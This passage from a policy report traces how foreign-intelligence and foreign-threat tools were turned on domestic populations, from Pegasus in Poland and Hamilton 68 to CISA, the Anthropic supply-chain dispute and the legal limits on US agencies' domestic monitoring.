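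In 2025 ICE gave Palantir $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, with deportation as the stated aim. The software is meant to provide "granular tracking" of immigrants, including those who leave on their own. Hubbard, in *Mission Creep*, warns that the same functions could track any group the government chose to flag. This fairly describes what the software can do, but its use against other groups is a prediction. The Privacy Act of 1974 would be a weak obstacle to such use, because it restricts agencies from sharing records on citizens but lets them share for "routine uses" that they define themselves.

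Outsiders may not know which tools exist. Lawfare reports that, according to records from a lawsuit, ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, under President Biden, when the public inventory listed 23. Vendors make the problem harder to contain. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), reporter Sam Biddle says of abilities once associated with the NSA or CIA that "those kinds of capabilities you can now just buy".

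### Poland's use of Pegasus

Pegasus is spyware made by NSO Group, an Israeli company. It takes over a phone, copies its messages and can switch on the microphone. NSO says it sells only to governments, for use against terrorism and serious crime. Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought Pegasus in 2017 with 25 million złoty from a Justice Ministry fund for victims of crime. State auditors found the payment unlawful because the bureau could take money only from the state budget.

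The best-known target was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign for the parliamentary election of October 2019. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had hacked his phone 33 times between April and October that year. State television broadcast doctored versions of messages from the phone. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of the governing party, later admitted that Poland had the software but denied that anyone had used it against the opposition.

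The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry into spyware in 2022, but the Polish government refused to meet its members. In 2023 the committee concluded that Pegasus in Poland was part of a system for watching the government's opponents and critics. Polish law required court approval, but judges saw only what the agencies chose to send them and might not learn that the tool was Pegasus. American judges had similarly approved the use of cell-site simulators without knowing it.

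After the opposition won the 2023 election, the new prosecutor general, Adam Bodnar, reported that three agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The agencies surely had good reason to watch some of them. In 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges the previous majority had chosen, ruled that a parliamentary inquiry in Warsaw was unlawful. But the European committee reported while the old government was still in office, so its findings do not depend on the new government's account.

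NSO's restriction relied on its customer to be honest about who counted as a serious criminal. Long after the 2019 election, the company told the European inquiry that it had ended its contracts with two EU countries. It did not name them, but the committee believed that Poland was one.

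## Labels for foreign threats applied at home: propaganda, disinformation and supply-chain risk

A label can do harm without the kind of spyware that Poland's anti-corruption bureau used against the opposition. Once an official or researcher labels a person, website or company part of a foreign threat, a platform may delete the person's posts, an advertiser may drop the website, or the Pentagon may stop buying from the company. Those who act on the label often don't know how its author arrived at it.

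### Hamilton 68

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, launched a public dashboard called Hamilton 68. It showed which hashtags, topics and links were popular among some 600 Twitter accounts that the alliance tied to Russian influence operations. In January 2018 two senior Democrats, Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Adam Schiff, cited its data when they asked Twitter and Facebook to investigate Russian promotion of #ReleaseTheMemo. Republicans were using that hashtag to demand the release of a House memo critical of the FBI's use of FISA.

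The researchers picked accounts mainly by behaviour. They looked for users who spread stories in step with the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik, users who openly backed Moscow, and accounts that seemed automated. They said the list also included enthusiasts with no connection to the Russian government, and people who had been influenced by the others and might not know it. An American who shared enough of the same stories could therefore be listed without ever having dealt with a Russian. The alliance kept the list secret so that Russian operators could not adapt, which also prevented the people on it from objecting.

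Twitter's staff identified the 644 accounts on the list, of which 36 had registered in Russia, according to company emails that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in January 2023. Yoel Roth, who later ran Twitter's trust and safety team, wrote that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots", but Twitter did not say so in public.

The emails don't prove that Russia wasn't involved in the other accounts. Russian operators took care to look American during the 2016 election, so the country of registration is weak evidence, and Twitter had a commercial interest in finding few Russians. But the alliance had already conceded, in describing its method, that many of the accounts might be sincere. Clint Watts, one of the dashboard's creators, said much the same to BuzzFeed News in February 2018. The alliance blamed journalists for reporting every trend on the dashboard as the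 work of Russian bots. That is partly fair, though reporters had no list of the accounts to check against. The dashboard that replaced it in 2019 follows only accounts openly tied to foreign governments, such as those of diplomats and state media, so the alliance doesn't have to guess who is foreign.

### The Global Engagement Center

President Obama created the Global Engagement Center (GEC) in the State Department in March 2016 to counter the propaganda of terrorist groups such as Islamic State. That December, Congress extended its work to propaganda by foreign states. This was a large change of purpose, but Congress made it openly and kept the word "foreign" in the center's mandate.

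Deciding who was foreign proved difficult. In May 2020 the GEC told reporters that it had found a network of Twitter accounts, probably linked to the Chinese government, that followed and amplified Chinese diplomats. Twitter reviewed a sample of more than 5,000 and replied that it included accounts belonging to governments, charities and journalists, whose work often requires them to follow diplomats.

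The GEC's grants connected it to the rating of American news sites. In 2021 it gave $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rates news sites for advertisers. In December 2022 the index listed the ten American outlets it considered riskiest, nearly all of them conservative or libertarian, including the *New York Post*, *The Federalist* and *Reason*. The State Department replied that its money had not paid for the American ratings. Nobody has shown that it did, though a grant for work abroad still helps to keep the whole organisation running and lends official approval to its method. *The Federalist*, *The Daily Wire* and the state of Texas sued the department in December 2023, arguing that it had helped to build tools that reduced the publishers' readership and advertising.

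Republicans in Congress blocked renewal of the Global Engagement Center, and it closed in December 2024. The State Department moved some of its staff to a smaller office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut in April 2025, saying it had censored Americans. The closures also left the government without a team that exposed Russian and Chinese campaigns abroad, work that few of the critics had objected to.

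### CISA and the Election Integrity Partnership

The Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, after Russian hacking the previous year. That gave the agency that became CISA a role in protecting voting machines and voter rolls. A task force on foreign influence followed in 2018. According to a 2022 report by the department's inspector general, CISA reorganised the task force in January 2021 so that it could deal with false information from any source. That November CISA's director, Jen Easterly, argued that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure".

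Through an internal reorganisation, CISA moved from protecting voting machines from hackers to worrying about what voters believe, which is a different kind of job. This change fits Koops's definition of function creep better than anything else in this section. The proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency, would give the agency a similar starting mandate.

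CISA also forwarded reports of false election claims from state and local officials to the platforms, a practice it called "switchboarding". The agency stopped doing this before the 2022 elections. In 2020 much of the same work went through the Election Integrity Partnership, which consisted of research groups at Stanford and the University of Washington, the analysis company Graphika and a lab at the Atlantic Council think tank. The partners looked for false or misleading claims about how to vote and claims that the result was illegitimate, without trying to determine whether the source was foreign. Their final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), explains that no federal agency had authority over election misinformation from domestic sources, and that the partnership meant to fill the gap.

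Analysts opened a "ticket" for each incident, investigated it and sometimes alerted a platform. Local election officials could submit reports through a federally funded centre, and the GEC, whose remit was foreign propaganda, could also submit them. The partnership recorded 639 tickets within its scope. Platforms acted on about 35% of the links it sent them, mostly by adding warning labels, and removed about 13%.

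Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued in 2023 that the government had used the partnership to censor speech through universities and hide its own role. They published a July 2020 email in which an Atlantic Council director wrote that the partners had set it up at the request of DHS and CISA. The partners replied that the idea came from Stanford students who had interned at CISA, that CISA neither paid for nor directed the work, and that the platforms made their own decisions. They also corrected a widely repeated claim that they had flagged 22 million tweets. They had flagged fewer than 3,000, and had collected the 22 million afterwards for research.

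The 35% figure suggests that the platforms felt free to ignore the partnership. But a company might turn down a university and still worry about an official who could regulate it, so the figure does not settle the critics' larger complaint. The partnership's output was mostly about Americans, many of them prominent conservatives, because most false claims about the 2020 election came from Americans. A list of such claims would have looked partisan however carefully the analysts worked, which is a reason for officials to stay out of compiling one.

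### *Murthy v. Missouri*

Missouri, Louisiana and five social-media users sued in 2022, alleging that the White House, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and CISA had pressed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred many officials from such contacts with platforms, and an appeals court later narrowed the order. The Supreme Court threw out the narrowed order on June 26, 2024, by six votes to three.

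The majority held that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning the right to bring the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had begun doing so before most of the official contacts. A plaintiff had to show that a particular official had probably caused a particular restriction, and that this was likely to happen again. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought one of the users, the health campaigner Jill Hines, had met this test in her claim against the White House.

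The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, though defenders sometimes cite the ruling as an acquittal. It also did not decide when persuading a platform becomes coercing it. Critics still quote the trial judge's findings, although the Supreme Court considered some of them plainly wrong. A month earlier, the justices had unanimously held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf, but how that principle applies to platforms remains unsettled.

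The obstacle is similar to the one in *Laird v. Tatum*, the 1972 case over the Army's files. When a platform removes someone's post, that person sees the platform's notice but not the official's email that may have prompted the removal.

The Trump administration settled what remained of the case in March 2026. The consent decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA for ten years from threatening platforms to make them suppress the plaintiffs' lawful speech. Because the administration already shared the plaintiffs' view of the case, the decree adds no evidence about what happened under President Biden. By the time of the settlement, CISA had put its election-disinformation staff on leave. The Election Integrity Partnership did no work after the 2022 elections, and Stanford cut back its research group in 2024 after the subpoenas and lawsuits.

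### The British and Dutch units

Britain's culture ministry set up the Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019. The unit focused at first on elections and hostile states, then turned to Covid-19 in 2020. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained records from the unit and its sister teams through data-access requests. In *Ministry of Truth* (2023), it reported that the teams had logged criticism of government policy by politicians, academics and journalists, including the Conservative MP David Davis. The ministry had also paid an AI company, Logically, more than £1 million to search social media.

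In a June 2023 fact sheet, the government denied that the unit had ever tracked individuals and pointed to a ban on referring posts by politicians and journalists to the platforms. The denial and the records can both be accurate, because a unit that collects posts by theme will still hold the names of the people who wrote them. The ban probably protected well-known critics from having posts removed, but it did nothing for ordinary people who made the same arguments. The unit has since become the National Security Online Information Team. In April 2024 the House of Commons culture committee criticised its lack of transparency and called for an independent review.

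The Dutch case is clearer, because an official inquiry examined it. In March 2020 the Dutch army set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC) to analyse how the pandemic was affecting society. Dutch soldiers train in this kind of analysis for missions abroad, and at home they may generally act only when a civilian authority asks for help. That November, the newspaper *NRC* revealed that the centre had been gathering social media information on Dutch citizens and movements, including opponents of the coronavirus measures, and passing reports to other authorities. The defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, halted its work within weeks. In 2023 a committee led by the law professor Jan Brouwer concluded that the centre had no legal basis for the work, a finding that did not depend on bad intentions or harm to any citizen.

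### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The label is more often given to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Anthropic is an American company, and the dispute was over how the Pentagon could use its models.

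The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely undisputed background. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

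That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

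On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

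The Pentagon's basic position was that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations, which is a reasonable rule for most equipment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of something vital reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael's memorandum went further, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

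"Lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance, however, because officials decide first what the law allows, as they did with the phone records.

Anthropic answered that it could not access or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Its restrictions were only contract terms, and it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it depended on the Pentagon's honesty to uphold them. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that if the Pentagon did not trust the company, it could simply stop buying.

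The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and by law, challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month and struck most of them down on August 27.

The older statute, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Lin held that the statute covers hidden attacks, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

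She based much of her reasoning on the government's conduct. The government had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before it called the company a danger, and officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model. In court, the government gave up the claim that Anthropic had special access to its installed models. The regulations also called for a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract.

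The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means. It also set aside final orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld, 2–1, the parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority read "manipulate" to include skilfully arranging or controlling something without any bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes the test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." The court accepted that Anthropic meant well. But it found that the risk remained even without a remote off-switch, because the Pentagon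 would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each version in training.

The two courts also disagreed about the motive. An extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows why the D.C. majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any Pentagon business, and Hegseth acted only when the negotiations failed. That timing fits a contract dispute well, but it explains less well why Hegseth at first tried to forbid contractors from any dealings with the company, which the government later conceded he had no legal authority to do.

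Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the 2018 law for deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the legislative record points to a different kind of threat from the one the majority drew from dictionary definitions.

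The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. That law therefore does not cover a supplier that is merely stubborn, while the 2018 law, for now, does. Whether this is mission creep depends on whether one judges a law's purpose by what Congress intended or by what the wording allows. Hegseth acted in public, unlike the officials who ran the watch lists. But Congress had aimed both laws chiefly at hostile outsiders and never voted to include a domestic company that refuses a contract term, though the 2018 wording was loose enough for the Pentagon to apply it to one.

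Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion stands until the court acts. Anthropic puts the cost of the designation in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The case shows other developers that refusing the Pentagon can be expensive, even when the refusal concerns surveillance of their own country's citizens.

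### The export-control directive on Fable 5

On June 12 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used a different foreign-threat power against the company. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the government feared adversaries could exploit a way round the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was.

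Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, and American rules have long covered foreigners inside the country too. Unlike the supply-chain label, the directive therefore did not stretch the purpose of the power behind it. But it was hard to apply because Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, to avoid breaking the order. The government later lifted the directive.

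## What the cases share, and the tools that stayed within their purpose

Few of the agencies that used a foreign-threat tool on people at home asked for new powers first. The agencies brought the tools into domestic use by five main routes, often combining two.

The easiest way to use a foreign intelligence tool at home is to search data the agency already holds, because nobody outside the agency has to agree or even know. The FBI did this when it looked up protesters in Section 702 data. Officials can also claim a foreign link. Once they suspect that foreigners are behind a movement, they can apply the looser rules of foreign intelligence to its members.

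Sometimes equipment or data passes to a new user without the rules that applied to the old one, as happened when city police acquired cell-site simulators. An agency can also buy data, mostly from brokers, that it would otherwise need a court order to get. American officials call such data "commercially available information". ICE's location-tracking tools are an example, although the purchase doesn't show whether or when officers used them at protests. Finally, an emergency can cut short the debate that a new use would normally cause.

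CISA took none of these routes. It went from foreign influence to false information from any source by reorganising an office.

The years in the table run from the first known use of the tool on people at home to the first substantial public account of it. Some starting dates are approximate.

| Case | Original purpose | Route | Rule in force | Years to exposure | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
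| SHAMROCK, searches by name | Foreign governments' telegrams | Searching data already held | Spoken assurances to the companies | About 11 (1964–75) | Church Committee, newspapers |
| MINARET | Foreign communications | Claimed foreign link | No statute; requesting agencies judged legality | 8 (1967–75) | Church Committee |
| CHAOS | Intelligence abroad | Claimed foreign link | The CIA's charter | 7 (1967–74) | Seymour Hersh, *New York Times* |
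| Army files | Preparing troops for riots | Emergency | No specific limit before 1971 | 5 (1965–70) | Christopher Pyle, a former officer |
| Phone records | Records for terrorism investigations | Emergency, then a secret reading of the law | Surveillance court orders | 7 (2006–13) | Edward Snowden |
| FBI searches for protesters | Foreigners' messages | Searching data already held | Search must be likely to find foreign intelligence | 3 (2020–23) | Justice Department reviewers, surveillance court |
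| Baltimore's cell-site simulators | Military and federal investigations | Passing on equipment | Orders meant for recorders of dialled numbers | 8 (2007–15) | A detective's testimony |
| Predators over protests | Border patrol | Passing on equipment | Policy against such flights | Days (2020, 2025) | Hobbyists, reporters |
| Pegasus in Poland | Terrorism and serious crime | Passing on equipment, by sale | Court approval, often without naming the tool | About 4 (2017–21) | Citizen Lab |
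| British disinformation unit | Elections and hostile states | Emergency | Ban on referring politicians' and journalists' posts | 3 (2020–23) | Big Brother Watch |
| Dutch army centre | Missions abroad | Emergency | A civilian authority must ask for help | Under 1 (2020) | *NRC* |

Nearly every programme had some rule to follow, but usually nobody outside the agency could see whether the programme followed it. The FBI's searches are the only case in which the regular overseers found the problem, with the help of the search logs.

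### Function creep and the boomerang effect

Koops defines function creep as a change of kind that people fail to acknowledge, and this fits eight of the eleven rows reasonably well. MINARET is the clearest case, since its 1969 charter quietly dropped the need for a foreign connection. The three rows that fit badly involve equipment that passed to a new user. A cell-site simulator locates phones whether the FBI or Baltimore's police use it, and Pegasus did in Poland what NSO had built it to do. The definition concerns what a data-handling system does, so it can miss a change in who uses it.

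Koops, as summarised by Kornweitz, also proposes that the people responsible for a system regularly review how it works and discuss how it might creep. If the system has already changed, they should argue why the change fits its purpose, or make the change more acceptable. This is sensible, but it relies on people inside the agency being willing to hold the discussion and able to see the system. The CIA's own inspectors could not open the CHAOS files, and DHS launched Mobile Fortify without a full privacy assessment.

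In *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018), the economists Coyne and Hall trace the tools to governments' attempts to control foreign populations. A government faces fewer legal limits there than at home, so it can experiment. Some of the methods later return, which Coyne and Hall call the "boomerang effect". In a review of the book, O'Connor lists three channels through which they return: people who bring their skills home, the organisations those people join and change, and the equipment itself.

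The career of Ralph Van Deman, an Army officer, shows all of this except the equipment. After 1898 he ran an intelligence bureau in the occupied Philippines that kept files on leading Filipinos' finances, friends and politics. When he came home in 1902 he found little interest in these skills, but he lobbied senior officers until the Army created a military intelligence division in 1917 and put him in charge. The division worked with a league of private citizens who reported on antiwar campaigners and suspected German sympathisers. Its code-breaking branch also read telegrams under a secret agreement with Western Union, a generation before SHAMROCK. This expansion was not permanent, though. The arrangement with the league became public in 1919, and the secretary of war called for an end to using private citizens as spies. In 1929 the secretary of state closed the code-breaking branch.

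The theory explains the cell-site simulators and the Predators, which Koops's definition misses, and it fits the Dutch soldiers, who had trained for missions abroad. It is weaker at explaining the watch lists and Poland, which bought its spyware ready-made. The NSA looked up Americans because the FBI, the Secret Service and the Army, worried about unrest at home, asked it to, and not because it had learned to do so by fighting in Vietnam. In most of the rows, somebody at home wanted the information, and that demand may matter as much as where the tool came from.

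Coyne and Hall count preparing for intervention as well as intervening, and they set aside the government's stated goals. Almost any foreign-intelligence programme qualifies under that definition, so it is hard to think of a counterexample. The table isn't evidence for their argument either, since most of its cases were chosen because a tool meant for use abroad was later used at home. COINTELPRO, which the FBI aimed at Americans from the start, shows that a government can target its own people without using its methods abroad first.

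Other critics doubt that methods move mainly in one direction, from abroad to home. Gilman's *The Chickens of Empire Come Home to Roost* reviews Stuart Schrader's history of American policing, in which police and counterinsurgency methods circulate together and the main character is a former Kansas City police chief. Morefield's *Beyond boomerang* (2020), a review of the same book, argues that the usual boomerang account misses how closely racist policing at home is tied to American power abroad. At a discussion of Coyne and Hall's book, Tirman, in the *"Tyranny Comes Home" Symposium*, said that "what is foreign becomes domestic and vice versa". The NSA's drug list supports this view, since a domestic narcotics bureau took a domestic policing problem to a foreign-intelligence agency.

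### What the table cannot show

The public knows of these eleven programmes because somebody exposed them. Reporters have little to write about when a programme keeps to its purpose, and a programme that strayed without being caught cannot appear in the table. The table therefore can't show how often mission creep happens. It also can't show that the routes cause mission creep, because agencies that keep to their purpose may search old data and lend equipment just as often.

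The column of years is also biased towards quick discoveries in its recent rows, because a programme that began in 2020 and takes ten years to come out would not be in the table yet. This may explain why exposure seems to have become quicker. It took between 4 and 11 years in the cases that began before 2020, and 3 years or less in those that began in 2020.

A fairer comparison needs systems that could have strayed and mostly did not.

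### Nuclear-test monitoring

The network that detects nuclear explosions comes closest to having stayed within its purpose. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs more than 300 facilities, which pick up vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive material. Its data centre sends member states both the raw data and its analysis. The CTBTO stresses that the data belong to the members. Each member can see all the data and decides for itself whether a suspicious event was a nuclear explosion.

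The network is now also used for tsunami warnings, climate research and tracking radiation, which CTBTO advertises on its *vDec* page. Outside scientists get the data under a free contract with legal conditions, according to *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science*, and their work helps to tell explosions from background noise. This partly supports Kornweitz's view that reuse is normal because people will find other uses for any good dataset. But here the operator announced the new uses, and they help the network do its original job.

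The sensors' technical limits matter more than the treaty's rules. A seismometer records nothing about anyone's opinions, so even a government with full access cannot use it to find its critics. Underwater microphones can pick up passing ships, but the treaty addresses that kind of problem. Its text, as published by the CTBTO, requires the organisation to use the least intrusive means that will do the job, ask only for data it needs, and protect what it learns about civil and military activities.

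The hardest test of these clauses would be an inspection of a site inside a suspected country, which is the organisation's most intrusive power. The organisation has never used that power because the treaty is not in force. According to the CTBTO (2025), 187 states have signed the treaty, but a preparatory commission still runs the network provisionally.

### Spy satellites over the United States

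Satellites are a harder case because they can photograph houses and vehicles. The United States first used them in the early 1960s to photograph the Soviet Union, but they also passed over American territory. Operators photographed American sites of known size to test the cameras, and the U.S. Geological Survey used the pictures for maps.

In 1975 the Rockefeller Commission, the same inquiry that examined CHAOS, found that the CIA had supplied pictures for flood and storm damage, forest inventories and the route of the Alaska pipeline. It thought a small share of the pictures might be going to law enforcement, which lay outside the CIA's proper role. The government then set up a Civil Applications Committee, chaired by the head of the Geological Survey, to handle civilian agencies' requests. The Congressional Research Service's *Satellite Surveillance* (2011) lists the committee's members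 in 2001, which included the agriculture, energy and transportation departments but not the Justice Department.

According to Richelson's *U.S. Reconnaissance Satellites* (2007), the government reportedly sometimes used satellites at home, to look at civil disturbances in Detroit in the 1960s and later at the Unabomber's cabin. Satellites also reportedly gave the Environmental Protection Agency leads for investigations, which made some at the CIA uneasy. But these requests were scattered over forty years, and none involved anything like a watch list.

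Concern for privacy is only part of the explanation. In 1968 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, said his two greatest worries about civilian use were that it might expose the source and that it might interfere with national security work. An official study group reported in 2005 that police had almost no dealings with the satellite system. Intelligence agencies feared that a criminal trial would reveal what the cameras could do, and police mostly investigated crimes after they happened. The group thought the system was too cautious and recommended a new office in DHS that would also serve law enforcement.

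DHS prepared to open that office in 2007. The House committee that oversees the department learned of it from the press that August, and its chairman, Bennie Thompson, complained that there had been "no briefing, no hearing, no phone calls". In December Congress barred spending on the office until DHS certified that it complied with privacy law and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had reviewed the certification. The auditor found in November 2008 that DHS had not fully justified its claim to comply. The Obama administration cancelled the office in June 2009, before it ever operated, according to The Washington Times (2009).

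The restraint may be weakening. Reuters' *Trump administration directs spy satellite agencies to surveil US-Mexico border* reported in March 2025 that the two agencies that run the satellites and analyse their pictures had joined the border crackdown. Reuters could not establish whether they would photograph American territory. One of them, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says in *Mapping Security* that it supplies DHS with "pattern of life analysis at suspect locations". This means studying people's routines at a place, which is much closer to police work than measuring snow is.

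The two systems differ from the programmes in the table in what the sensor can detect, who controls it and who gets the results. Seismometers cannot identify anyone. The satellites can show much more, but the requests went through a committee led by map-makers, and most of the recipients had no power to arrest people. The Predators, by contrast, belonged to the department that wanted to fly them over protests. Model testing is the form of AI monitoring most like a seismometer, because the tester need not see any customers.

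But demand was also low. Police have little use for pictures of forests, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how much satellites would add to ordinary law enforcement. The controls came under serious pressure only in 2007, and they held because a newspaper reported the plan before the office opened, while Congress could still refuse to fund it. An AI company's logs would be far more tempting because they contain names and can be searched in seconds.

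### Warning signs

Someone judging a monitoring arrangement can look for these signs, which don't require access to secrets in every case:

- The task is to find something whose absence nobody can prove. CHAOS grew each time it reported no foreign control of the protests.
- Staff can search by name when the purpose doesn't need names. A change in how the companies stored telegrams gave SHAMROCK this ability without any new permission.
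- Some searches leave no record, as with the FBI's filter tool.
- The office that wants a new use can waive the rule against it. DHS did this when it flew Predators over protests.
- Judges approve requests without learning which tool the agency will use, as they did in Poland.
- The word "foreign" disappears from a unit's remit through an internal reorganisation, as at CISA.
- Officials prepare a new use before they tell the legislators who oversee them. The satellite office of 2007 began this way, and it is the one case here in which the legislators found out in time.

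## Checking what each agency may lawfully do at home

The past cases show that a rule alone guarantees little, but judges and inspectors need a rule to enforce if they are to stop a misuse. American law restrains some agencies far more than others. For each body that might monitor frontier AI, it is worth checking whether it may collect information on U.S. persons, whether it can force a company to hand over records, and who outside it reviews what it does.

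### The agencies' powers

The CIA has the plainest prohibition. Congress wrote it into the National Security Act of 1947, and the current text, reproduced by Justia, still denies the agency's director any "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". The Rockefeller Commission's *Legal Analysis* concluded that everything the CIA does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence. That requirement limits the agency's purposes but not where it works, so the staff of CHAOS could compile an index of Americans and still believe they were doing their job.

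Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, adds more detailed rules for all the intelligence agencies. It bars the CIA from electronic surveillance inside the United States, except for testing, training and protection against eavesdropping. Agencies other than the FBI may gather foreign intelligence inside the country only if they are not trying to learn about Americans' domestic activities. A president can amend the order without Congress.

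The NSA has no equivalent of the CIA's statutory ban. FISA generally requires it to get a court order to intercept communications inside the country or to target an American there, and Order 12333 governs most of its work abroad. Under the order, the defence secretary and the attorney general approve procedures that list the kinds of information on U.S. persons that the NSA and military intelligence may collect. These procedures treat anything the public can buy as "publicly available".

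According to the Congressional Research Service, the repeal of Section 702 also repealed the neighbouring sections, up to 705. One of them required a court order before an agency could target an American abroad. Once the existing orders expire, the main safeguard for Americans abroad will be a rule in Executive Order 12333 that the attorney general must find probable cause to think the person is an agent of a foreign power.

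The order also allows intelligence agencies to lend equipment and expert staff to other federal departments, though the lending agency's general counsel must approve any loan of staff. The NSA could therefore help the FBI analyse chatbot records that the FBI had lawfully obtained, even if the NSA could not have collected them itself.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces "to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. People often assume the act keeps the military out of domestic surveillance. In 2025 President Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six American cities, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, and states challenged some of these deployments. That September Judge Charles Breyer held that troops in Los Angeles had broken the act by setting up perimeters, blocking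 traffic and controlling crowds. An appeals court put Breyer's order on hold within days. In December the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the Guard around Chicago while the case continued, because the government had not shown any authority for the military to execute the laws in Illinois.

These rulings concern soldiers on the street. Another statute lets the armed forces give police information collected during normal operations and requires them to consider police needs when planning. Although the Posse Comitatus Act would probably stop a soldier from arresting someone over a chatbot conversation, it would do little to stop a military analyst from giving the conversation to police.

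The FBI has the widest powers at home. It can seek warrants, obtain grand jury subpoenas through prosecutors, and apply to the surveillance court. It can also issue national security letters, which require communications companies to hand over basic account records without a judge's approval. Its agents may open an "assessment", the lowest level of inquiry, without any evidence of a crime if they have an authorised purpose. The attorney general's guidelines forbid investigations based solely on speech that the First Amendment protects, but a later attorney general can rewrite them.

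DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis may collect information only openly or from public sources, and it cannot compel anyone to hand information over. Those limits did not prevent it from circulating reports on journalists' tweets during the 2020 Portland protests. Other parts of the department can compel disclosure. In 2025 DHS used an administrative subpoena, which does not need a judge's prior approval, to seek the names behind Instagram accounts that tracked immigration raids. It withdrew the subpoena after a legal challenge.

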